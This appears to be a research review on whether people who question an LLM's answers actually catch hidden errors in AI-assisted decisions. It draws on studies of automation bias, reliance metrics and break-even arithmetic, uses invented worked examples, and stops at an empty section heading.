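# Human-in-the-loop dialogue as a way to find hidden errors in AI-assisted decisions: evidence and limits

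## The case for dialogue and how to measure a caught error

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system proposes an answer, such as a diagnosis, a hiring recommendation or code, and a person decides what to do with it. That person is a human in the loop if they can question, change or reject the answer before it takes effect. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) defines the role by the power to override the AI's recommendation, and notes that researchers and policymakers have often called for such a person in lending, hiring and healthcare as a last defence against the system's failures.

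Older decision aids gave a score or a label, which the user could accept or reject. A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that answers in ordinary language, can also respond when the user objects. Dialogue means an exchange in which the person asks or objects and the AI replies. People who use LLMs for decisions often hear that they should question the answers, on the theory that conversation will reveal mistakes. Some safeguard is plainly necessary. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users in February 2026, and described systems that excelled at hard problems but still failed at some seemingly simple ones.

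The theory matters most for hidden errors, which are mistakes in an AI-assisted decision that nobody can find by reading the output alone, however carefully. To find one, a person needs evidence from their own knowledge, an outside source, or the AI's answers to questions. Asking the AI is appealing mainly because it takes little effort and no expertise to begin.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that organisations often adopt an AI system because they expect it to make better decisions than an expert, so it is odd to then rely on the expert to correct it. This objection to human oversight is strong when the person and the system work from the same information, but weaker when the person knows something that nobody told the AI. Asking a question or challenging the AI's answer is then the natural way to bring that knowledge in.

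### Dialogue, review, approval and audit

In a one-off review, a person reads an output and either accepts or rejects it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this type in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, showing 240 people used-car listings with a verdict from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, on whether the asking price was reasonable. The researchers had generated every verdict in advance, so participants could not ask questions.

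An approval button demands less of a person than dialogue does. The system stops until someone clicks, but the click doesn't show whether they have read what they are approving. An audit may find an error and prevent the next one, but the auditor is not in the loop because the decision has already taken effect.

In practice, a dialogue can become a series of approvals. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted output without checking it. One described long exchanges with a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code with little supervision) in which most of their replies amounted to "yes", "no" or a request to fix whatever had failed. Others approved commands without reading them. The number of messages is therefore a poor sign of whether anyone examined the work.

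### What would reveal the error

Errors differ in what it takes to expose them. Suppose a bakery asks an LLM whether to buy or lease a delivery van, and the model recommends buying. The advice could be wrong in at least five ways.

| Kind of error | In the van example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible slip | The yearly costs do not add up to the total in the answer | Careful reading |
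| Invented fact or source | The answer relies on a tax allowance that does not exist | Looking up the allowance outside the conversation |
| Faulty step | The answer compares a purchase price before tax with lease payments after tax | Seeing the working and redoing it |
| Hidden assumption | The figures hold for 10,000 km a year, and the bakery drives 40,000 | Asking what must be true for the advice to hold, and knowing the real mileage |
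| Missing option | A courier firm would cost less than either choice | Asking for alternatives, or knowing the trade |

Of these errors, only the visible slip is never hidden. A faulty step is hidden when the answer leaves out its working, but a reader who can follow the working can spot the fault once it is shown. An invented source looks like a real one until someone searches for it. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees recalled an AI citing an article that did not exist, and said the discovery "snapped me out of it".

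Hidden assumptions are premises that the decision depends on but that appear in neither the output nor the conversation. Every sentence in the van advice might be true, so a reader who checked each one would find nothing to correct. Nor would this check reveal the missing option. A general challenge such as "are you sure?" doesn't direct attention to any of these errors in particular.

An experiment in the same work by Dissanayake and colleagues shows how much the visibility of a defect matters. Thirty-six people each completed six Python programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced defective code. In some tasks the defect made the supplied checks fail, and a comment described the problem. In others the defect was silent, meaning the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. Participants could question the agent, read the code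 and run their own tests, and the instructions told them that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. They readily spotted the visible failures but resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%), with rates on individual tasks from 8% to 75%.

Participants' confidence gave little warning of silent defects. For 34 of the 43 that got through, the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most participants were moderately skilled programmers working on short tasks in a laboratory, so the 39% is not an estimate for professional software teams.

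### Four conditions for a catch

For a conversation to expose a hidden error, four things have to happen in order:

1. The person questions the output.
2. The question reaches the error.
3. The AI's reply differs according to whether the output is wrong.
4. The person reads the reply correctly and acts on it.

To catch the error in the van example, the owner has to ask a question that can expose it, such as "what mileage did you assume?" rather than "is that your final recommendation?" The model then has to give the 10,000 km figure, and the owner has to notice that it is far too low and reopen the decision.

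The chance of a catch by this route is the product of four chances, each conditional on the steps before it:

P(catch) = P(asks) × P(reaches the error, if asked) × P(reply differs, if reached) × P(reads and acts, if it differs)

In a hypothetical but plausible case, a person questions 30% of wrong outputs, half of those questions address the error, 60% of the replies to those questions reveal it, and the person acts correctly on 70% of the replies that do. The conversation then catches about 6% of the errors (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.063), even though none of the four rates looks disastrous by itself.

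With these numbers, persuading people to question every output would more than triple the share of errors caught, but only to 21%. To catch 60% of errors with four equally reliable steps, each step would have to succeed about 88% of the time. People also catch some errors without asking the AI, because they already know the answer or look it up. A full count has to add these catches to the product of the four steps' success rates.

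The rates can be multiplied only if each is conditional on success at the earlier steps. Suppose half of a workforce are experts who manage each step 90% of the time, and the other half are novices who manage each step 10% of the time. Averaging each step over the whole workforce gives 50%, and multiplying the averages gives a catch rate of 6%. The true rate is about 33%, nearly all of it due to the experts. Real data also show large differences between people. In the programming experiment, self-rated beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people.

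A user can learn from the AI's reply to a challenge only if the AI responds differently to the same question when its answer is wrong than when it is right. The AI doesn't have to admit its errors often. Suppose a user challenges 100 answers, 20 of which are wrong. If the AI backs down on 60% of the wrong answers and 60% of the right ones, 20% of the answers it abandons are wrong, the same share as before, so the user has learned nothing. If it backs down on 60% of the wrong answers but only 10% of the right ones, 12 of the 20 answers it abandons are wrong, so backing down is evidence of a mistake. Backing down is a less reliable sign of a mistake when errors are rare. With the same behaviour and an error rate of 2%, only about 11% of the abandoned answers would be wrong.

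Research on human oversight usually sets different requirements. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the claim from earlier work that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power (they can change the outcome), epistemic access (they can know what is going on), self-control (they can govern their own conduct) and fitting intentions (they mean to do the job). These requirements concern the overseer and their role, whereas the four conditions above concern a single exchange. An overseer who meets every requirement can still ask a question that misses the error.

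A closer precedent is *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which separates monitoring from intervention and treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer searches for cues that something is wrong and may miss some. Dissanayake and colleagues likewise tracked each silent defect through stages, from surface checking to a successful fix. Some participants ran only generic checks, others never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and some had such evidence but misinterpreted it. People can therefore miss the same defect for different reasons, and a remedy that addresses one reason may not help with another.

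### The measures of reliance

Signal detection also suggests measuring two error rates separately, the rate at which reviewers accept wrong outputs and the rate at which they reject right ones.

In a hypothetical set of 100 decisions, each with two possible answers, the AI is wrong on 20. A reviewer writes down an answer before seeing the AI's, then accepts or rejects the AI's answer. The reviewer rejects 12 of the AI's wrong answers and accepts 8, and also rejects 16 of its 80 right answers. When the AI is wrong, the reviewer's first answer is right 15 times, and the reviewer keeps it in 12 of those cases. When the AI is right, the reviewer's first answer is wrong 24 times, and the reviewer switches to the AI's answer in 8 of those cases.

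| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of wrong AI outputs that the person rejects or corrects | 12 of 20, 60% |
| Overreliance | Accepting AI advice when it is wrong | 8 of 20, 40% |
| False override rate | Share of right AI outputs that the person wrongly rejects (underreliance) | 16 of 80, 20% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept their answer | 12 of 15, 80% |
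| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched | 8 of 24, 33% |
| Agreement | Share of all decisions that match the AI's output | 72 of 100, 72% |
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are right | 76 of 100, 76% |

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues introduced RSR and RAIR in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). They wanted to distinguish people who gave up a right answer because of the AI's advice from people who would have been wrong anyway. The person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. They excluded the four in which the first answer and the advice agree, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the same exclusion.

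This limit is serious for hidden errors. In the example, the reviewer made the same mistake as the AI in 5 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, and never noticed. RSR excludes those 5 cases, so it is 80% while the catch rate is 60%. An assumption shared by the person and the AI would produce this kind of error. RSR and RAIR also require the person's first answer, which someone who consults an LLM before forming a view does not have. Schoeffer and colleagues observe that many real decisions involve no independent human judgement before the AI's, and that people who do write one down may anchor on it. The catch rate requires only the AI's output, the final decision and the correct answer.

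Each of the two relative measures is misleading without the other. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, first alone and then with AI advice, on a set of reviews chosen so that the AI was wrong on half. In the group that saw the advice without any explanation, RSR was 72% and RAIR was 30%. Participants therefore kept their first answer in 72% of the disagreements where it was right and in 70% of those where it was wrong. They were attached to their answers and showed almost no ability to tell the AI's good advice from its bad. RSR alone would have suggested that they resisted bad advice well.

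Papers define reliance and overreliance differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that when the person, the AI and the final decision are all wrong, the traditional definition counts the case as overreliance, while Schemmer's gives it no label. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the chance that the decision-maker follows the AI when it and the human recommendation differ, regardless of which is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues against grading reliance by outcome, because if the AI can be expected to do better than the person, deferring to it is a sound strategy even when it turns out to be wrong. That is fair to the person deciding, but an error still harms the patient or borrower it affects, so a count of caught errors has to go by outcomes.

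### Why accuracy and agreement do not show it

The reviewer in the example caught most of the AI's errors but scored 76%, while accepting everything would have scored 80%. A comparison with other imaginary reviewers of the same 100 outputs shows that neither score indicates how many errors the reviewer caught.

| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 20 | Right answers rejected, of 80 | Agreement | Accuracy |
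|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, from the example | 12 | 16 | 72% | 76% |
| B | 0 | 4 | 96% | 76% |
| C | 20 | 8 | 72% | 92% |
| D | 0 | 28 | 72% | 52% |
| E, accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 80% |

A and B have the same accuracy, though B caught nothing. A, C and D agree with the AI equally often, but their catch rates are 60%, 100% and zero. Schoeffer and colleagues derive the range of accuracy possible at a given rate of agreement. When the AI is right 70% of the time and a person follows 70% of its recommendations, final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on which recommendations the person rejects.

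Experimenters still rely on these figures. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments chosen because they measured appropriate reliance in some form. Of these, 16 reported accuracy, 13 reported overreliance, and only 8 reported underreliance. Omitting underreliance is risky because the easiest way to catch more errors is to reject more of the AI's advice, including advice that is correct. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) found that when an AI played devil's advocate, overreliance fell and underreliance rose, whether the AI performed well or badly.

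### The break-even rule

A reviewer improves on the AI only if the errors they catch outnumber the right answers they spoil. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the catch rate and f the false override rate. Someone who accepts everything is right in a share 1 − e of cases. A reviewer keeps (1 − e)(1 − f) of the right answers and adds c × e from the caught errors, so final accuracy is

(1 − e)(1 − f) + c × e

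Subtracting 1 − e leaves c × e − f × (1 − e). The reviewer therefore comes out ahead when

c × e > f × (1 − e)

In the example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The difference is the four points that the reviewer lost. The derivation assumes that rejecting a wrong answer yields a right one, which is true when there are only two options. With more options, the person can replace one wrong answer with another, so c should count only the errors they correct.

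As the AI improves, the rule becomes much harder to satisfy. The table shows the highest false override rate at which a reviewer with a 60% catch rate still breaks even.

| AI error rate | Errors caught per 1,000 decisions | Right AI answers per 1,000 | Highest tolerable false override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 800 | 15% |
| 10% | 60 | 900 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 30 | 950 | 3.2% |
| 2% | 12 | 980 | 1.2% |

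Schoeffer and colleagues prove a related limit that holds even for a person who detects every error. If the person follows fewer than 2 × (AI accuracy) − 100% of the recommendations, the final accuracy must be lower than the AI's own. For an AI that is right 98% of the time, the threshold is 96%, so anyone who rejects more than 4% of its outputs does worse than someone who rejects none. Rejecting every output that raises a doubt is therefore harmful with an AI this accurate, though questioning every output may not be.

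In the used-car experiment, the advice was right 75% of the time. Across all conditions, participants rejected right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, which gives a catch rate of about 39% and a false override rate of about 28%. At that catch rate, the break-even false override rate is 13%. Average accuracy in the four conditions ranged from 62% to 67%, so every group would have done better by always accepting the advice.

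One group saw only the AI's overall verdict, while another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with a short explanation. The second group was more accurate (66.9% against 61.8%) but had a lower catch rate (35.4% against 43.8%). Mishra and colleagues found no reliable difference in how the four groups handled wrong advice, so the drop in catch rate between these two is uncertain. The second group did clearly accept correct advice more often. The gap between catch rate and false override rate, a simple gauge of whether people can tell wrong advice from right, was about 12 points in one group and 13 in the other. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't show better oversight, because scores rose when people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right.

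This analysis gives a missed error and a false override equal weight, which is more suitable for pricing used cars than for cancer screening. If a missed error is k times as harmful as a false override, the rule becomes k × c × e > f × (1 − e). With a 60% catch rate, a 2% error rate and k = 10, the tolerable false override rate rises from 1.2% to about 12%.

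## Automation bias and how often people question an answer

A conversation can expose an error only if the person questions the output. The main obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system did not flag it. The bakery owner makes the first kind of error by buying the van on the model's advice despite already having a cheaper lease quote, and the second by never thinking about mileage because the answer did not mention it. Dialogue is less likely to fix an error of omission, because the output contains nothing to object to.

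### Bias, complacency and reasonable deference

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka ran experiments in simulated cockpits with automated aids that sometimes failed. Participants missed events that the aids did not announce, and acted on false alerts even when other instruments contradicted them. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained this behaviour as a result of limited attention. People shift their attention away from a system that seems reliable, so they may not look at contrary evidence, or may look at it without taking it in.

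Complacency is a related failing, in which a person monitors a system too little. It may cause no harm for years if the system makes no mistakes. Trust is an attitude rather than a behaviour. An employee may distrust a tool but follow it to meet a deadline, or trust it and still check its work.

Deferring to an AI system can also be sensible, as *In Search of Verifiability* argues, and whether it is depends partly on the cost of checking. With e again as the AI's error rate, let c be the share of its errors that a check would catch, L the loss from an error and k the cost of a check. Checking pays when

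e × c × L > k

If 2% of answers are wrong, a check catches 60% of those errors and each error costs £1,000, a check saves £12 on average. A person who skips a £20 check is therefore making a reasonable choice. The term "bias" fits better when someone disregards contrary evidence that they already have or could easily get. Experiments usually record only whether people followed wrong advice, which doesn't show whether they were biased or made a reasonable choice.

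### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people accept a chatbot's wrong answers when they are free to ignore them. In their first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory tried seven puzzles from a cognitive reflection test, in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. A randomly chosen 238 could also consult an assistant running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale either way. The model's age matters little because the researchers fixed its answers.

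People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice in 92.7% of cases and wrong advice in 79.8%, giving a catch rate of 20.2% and a false override rate of 7.3%. By the break-even rule, even if a reviewer with those rates replaced every rejected wrong answer with the right one, they would do better than someone who accepts everything only if the AI were wrong more than about 27% of the time. In the experiment, the AI was wrong about half the time.

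The 79.8% overstates how much the chatbot changed people's minds, because many would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. People without the chatbot solved only 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, so access to wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. People consulted the chatbot on only 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong, so consulting it lowered accuracy by about 27 points, assuming that an unopened chat had no effect.

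In a third experiment, with 450 people online, Shaw and Nave gave one group $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had solved it. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they consulted, against 20.0% in the control group. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than just rejecting more of it. Their break-even error rate was about 16%, against 38% for the control group. Wrong advice still lowered their accuracy, from 64.2% on puzzles without an assistant to 45.5% on those where the assistant was wrong. The experiment combined money with feedback, so it can't separate their effects.

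Access to the assistant also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77% with it and 65% without. In the third, people were about as confident in their answers when the AI was wrong as when it was right, so their confidence gave them little help in deciding which answers to question. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

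Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best policy. However, their participants could work out each puzzle without outside information, which gave them grounds for doubt that many users lack.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A person who doubts an answer can also decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether they still do so when AI advice is available. Participants all got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. The researchers chose details that StepFun's model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong. Several stronger models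 often answered most of the questions correctly, but every model tested failed on the hardest one.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could press a button to consult the model. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so a second experiment used recorded wrong answers instead. In that experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for those who could consult it.

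The other three experiments also varied the stakes. Half of the participants earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". People chose whether to see the advice in Studies 2 and 3, but it appeared automatically in Study 4, as AI summaries do above search results.

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right answers, without AI | Right answers, with AI |
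|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the advice replaced right answers they would have given without it, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. Only Study 2 measured self-reported confidence. Without payment, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it.

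Payment made people somewhat more careful. In Study 3, where they saw a reminder of the payment rule with every question, they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions rather than 5.3. "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8%, still far below the 41% among paid participants without AI. In all three experiments, under the payment rule, people with AI would have lost an average of about 6 cents a question, and people without it about 1 cent.

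Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice cannot count as sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong. Following it did lead to bad results, but it could still have been a reasonable choice given what participants knew. They did not know, and did not find out during the task, that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Under the payment rule, answering paid more on average than saying "I don't know" whenever the chance of being right was above 50%, and someone used to good answers from chatbots could reasonably have expected those odds. The experiments do show how readily people treat an available answer as knowledge, and people who no longer feel unsure have little reason to question it.

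### The effort of objecting

Accepting an answer usually takes less work than disputing it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether that difference matters by having 2,784 people check figures from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. On each screen, participants saw a table and a value and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had prepared the values but presented them as an AI's output. To reject a value, half of the participants only had to mark it as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

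People who had to supply the right value made fewer corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result as evidence that mental shortcuts contribute to automation bias. But although the extra work made people miss more errors, it also made them reject fewer correct values. Raw accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (68% against 66%), but a statistical model that accounted for differences between participants found no difference in accuracy. The extra effort seems to have made people more reluctant to object in general, but no worse at telling errors from correct values. The same may be true in a chat, where challenging an answer takes more thought than approving it with one word.

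A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect. Whether the first three values were all correct or all wrong also made no difference, although nobody told participants how they had done on those. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with a wrong value and 55 seconds on screens with a correct one, which suggests that errors did not generally make them look harder.

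How often participants caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of misspelt or made-up numbers and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the participants about AI a week earlier. Those who were sceptical of it caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but also rejected more correct values. Their scepticism helped in this task because four of the seven scored values were wrong. If an AI were wrong 5% of the time, being as ready to object could lower accuracy.

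### Whether expertise protects

An expert is more likely than a crowd worker to know something that contradicts a wrong answer. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of automation bias in experts. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They were shown suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

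| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience considerably reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when given one. The study compared accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, so some of each gap reflects help from the right ones rather than harm from the wrong ones.

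In a later mammography study of omission errors, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's trade-press report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Readers looked at those cancers less often and more briefly, in line with Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation. Such readers have the skill in principle to challenge the AI, but may never notice a reason to.

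Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, designed a randomized trial to study the same question in physicians using ChatGPT-4o for diagnosis. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the physicians had training in AI and used the model voluntarily, and the trial compared erroneous recommendations with error-free ones. Like the 2023 mammography experiment, this design measures the harm of bad advice relative to good advice, so it cannot show whether a physician would have done better without the model.

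In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate. They replaced a right judgement with the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), and a wrong judgement with a right one in another 29. The 7% is much lower than the 79.8% in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but it is a share of all assessments, not just those where the expert was first right and the AI wrong. The experts also committed to a judgement before seeing the AI's estimate, which is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer.

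*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants again gave a first answer before seeing the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong recommendation at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the public. Both groups were more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice, and the cadets' background did not appear to make them more willing to follow right advice. As in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews, resistance to bad advice may therefore reflect attachment to one's first answer.

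### Do planted errors exaggerate the problem?

Sceptics can fairly object that these experiments are unlike real work. Researchers plant errors at rates no organisation would tolerate, show them to people who expect the tool to work, and often recruit participants who lose nothing by accepting them. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports part of this objection. Five of the studies in which it found automation bias used online crowd workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks. Three other studies gave experts tasks that matched their real work and found much weaker evidence of bias. Four more, all using experts on suitable tasks, found none.

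The objection is weaker against the radiologists, because reading mammograms is a normal part of their work. Planted errors also let researchers measure how often people catch an error once it has occurred. A researcher who waited for natural errors might need thousands of cases and might not recognise the errors. But the catch rate for planted errors doesn't measure how often harm will occur. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time and people accept 80% of its wrong answers, 16 in every 1,000 decisions go wrong this way.

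A high error rate may also make an experiment understate automation bias, at least when people can see the errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid to use the tool on further tasks, with a $0.50 reward for success. Average bids fell from $0.27 after one failure to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People responded to the errors, but not strongly. If they had taken the success rate they saw as their own chance of winning, the value of using the tool would have fallen from $0.45 to $0.25.

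Users cannot adjust in this way to errors they never discover. A hidden error looks like a success, so a person who accepts one may trust the tool more afterward. After each answer, Shaw and Nave told the group that rejected twice as much wrong advice whether the answer was right. People outside the laboratory seldom get this feedback.

The percentages from these experiments are not reliable estimates for a hospital or an office. The evidence is stronger that wrong advice makes people more likely to give wrong answers, since this happened with both crowd workers and radiologists. The size of the effect depends on the task, what people know and whether they form their own view first.

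### Questions in recorded conversations

Records of real chats avoid the problem of planted errors. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied two collections of conversations, one that users had shared publicly and one recorded with users' consent. They used an AI model to classify the message each user wrote immediately after an answer. Of these messages, 368,644 replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. The model labelled 28.7% of these replies as checking, such as asking for a source, or as challenging, such as pointing out a mistake. It labelled the rest as accepting, which meant only that the user carried on without visibly questioning the answer.

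Catching errors depends on how often people question wrong answers. The 28.7% figure doesn't measure this, because the records don't show which answers were wrong. Users might have questioned most of the errors or hardly any. The records also don't show what users did outside the chat, so someone who looked up a claim, found it to be true and moved on would count as accepting it. The classifier adds some uncertainty too. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of its checking and challenging labels in a sample, but nobody measured how many such replies it had missed.

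The data also exclude answers that received no reply, including those that a user read, believed and acted on. If each of the 98,007 conversations ended with one more checkable answer that the user didn't question, the share of answers questioned would fall from 28.7% to about 23%.

Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of the 18,847 conversations with at least five relevant replies, more than 70% of those replies contained questions or objections. Such conversations were more common when the user had opened with a request for technical help (14.0%) than with a writing task (5.2%), probably because users can easily see that a command has failed but may not notice a weak argument in an essay. The wording of an answer had little to do with whether users questioned it, and they were only slightly more likely to check an answer that expressed uncertainty.

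Most answers also gave users little to check against, even if they sounded well sourced. Biswas and Lin detected language that appealed to research, experts or another outside authority in 31.9% of the answers, but a written web address in only 1.33%, a ratio of about 24 to 1. A small audit suggested that a third of the detected appeals were false positives, which would lower the ratio to about 16 to 1. Some users may also have seen links that the saved records did not preserve.

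The checking label covers both "What is your source?" and "Are you sure?". Asking for a source may lead the user to a document they can read, while asking whether the system is sure sends them back to the system that produced the claim. Neither question is about the mileage assumed in the van advice.

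## Hidden assumptions that the conversation never reaches

A person who questions an answer may still ask about the wrong thing. Hidden assumptions make this likely, because nothing in the conversation points to them.

### What makes an assumption hidden

An unstated premise counts as a hidden assumption only if the decision depends on it. A reviewer can test this by supposing the premise is false and checking whether the recommendation still stands. All advice rests on many unstated premises, but most of them are true, and a hidden assumption produces a hidden error only when it is false.

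In an invented example, a health service manager asks an LLM whether to close a clinic and uploads the clinic's records, which show 20,000 visits last year and 14,000 this year. The model advises closing the clinic because recorded visits fell by 30%. However, the records omit the telephone consultations that the clinic introduced this year. Staff handled 7,000 of these, so the clinic provided 21,000 consultations, 5% more than last year.

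This mistake differs from three others that it resembles:

- **A false statement** is untrue as written. If the model had said that visits fell by half, the manager could have found the mistake by looking at the records.
- **A reasoning slip** is a faulty step between premises and conclusion. If the model had divided the 6,000 lost visits by 14,000 and reported a 43% fall, redoing the sum would have exposed it.
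- **An ambiguity** is wording with more than one meaning. "Visits" could mean face-to-face appointments or all consultations. It leads to a hidden assumption when someone settles on one meaning without saying so.

The figures in the clinic advice match the records, and the arithmetic is right. But the advice relies on the false premise that recorded visits measure how much patients use the clinic.

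### What four questions would return

The manager could challenge the advice in several ways. The replies below are also invented, but they are typical of what the manager would be asking for in each case.

| Question | Likely reply | What the manager learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | Yes, visits fell from 20,000 to 14,000, which is a substantial decline | The model stands by its answer |
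| "Show your calculation" | 6,000 ÷ 20,000 = 30% | The arithmetic is right |
| "What could be wrong?" | The fall may be temporary, a nearby clinic may have opened, or the records may be incomplete | One of several possibilities is worth following up |
| "What counts as a visit?" | The records list face-to-face appointments and contain no figures for telephone or video consultations | The 30% leaves out telephone calls |

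The first two questions test whether the conclusion follows from the records, but not whether the records measure the right thing. The model would give the same replies about a clinic with no telephone service, where closing might be the right decision, so the replies aren't evidence for or against closing this one. They could even do harm if the manager takes correct arithmetic as a sign that the advice is sound.

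Asking "What counts as a visit?" leads directly to the error. "What could be wrong?" might also reach it, but only if the answer lists incomplete records and the manager picks out that item. The manager doesn't need to suspect anything about telephones to ask what the most important number in the advice counts and what it leaves out, which answers the objection that anyone who knows to ask about visits already half suspects the answer. That general question would be worth asking about any recommendation based on a figure.

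### Who has the missing fact

Whether a question can work also depends on where the missing fact is.

| Who has the fact | In the clinic example | What would bring it out |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person | The manager knows about the telephone service but doesn't think to mention it | The model asks, or the manager volunteers it |
| Only the AI | A note in the uploaded file says that it covers face-to-face appointments only, and the manager hasn't read it | The manager asks what the figures cover |
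| Nobody, and both believe something false | The manager and the model both take the records to be complete | Evidence from outside the conversation |
| Nobody, and neither has a view | Neither knows how the clinic records telephone calls | A question exposes the gap, and the clinic's staff fill it |

If neither the manager nor the model has a view on whether the records are complete, a model response that flags this uncertainty gives the manager a reason to phone the clinic. If both wrongly treat the records as complete, each will confirm the other's mistake, and a longer conversation may only make them more certain. Dialogue is most likely to expose the error when one of them has the missing fact, but research on groups shows that people often fail to share facts that only they have.

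### Groups that miss what one member knows

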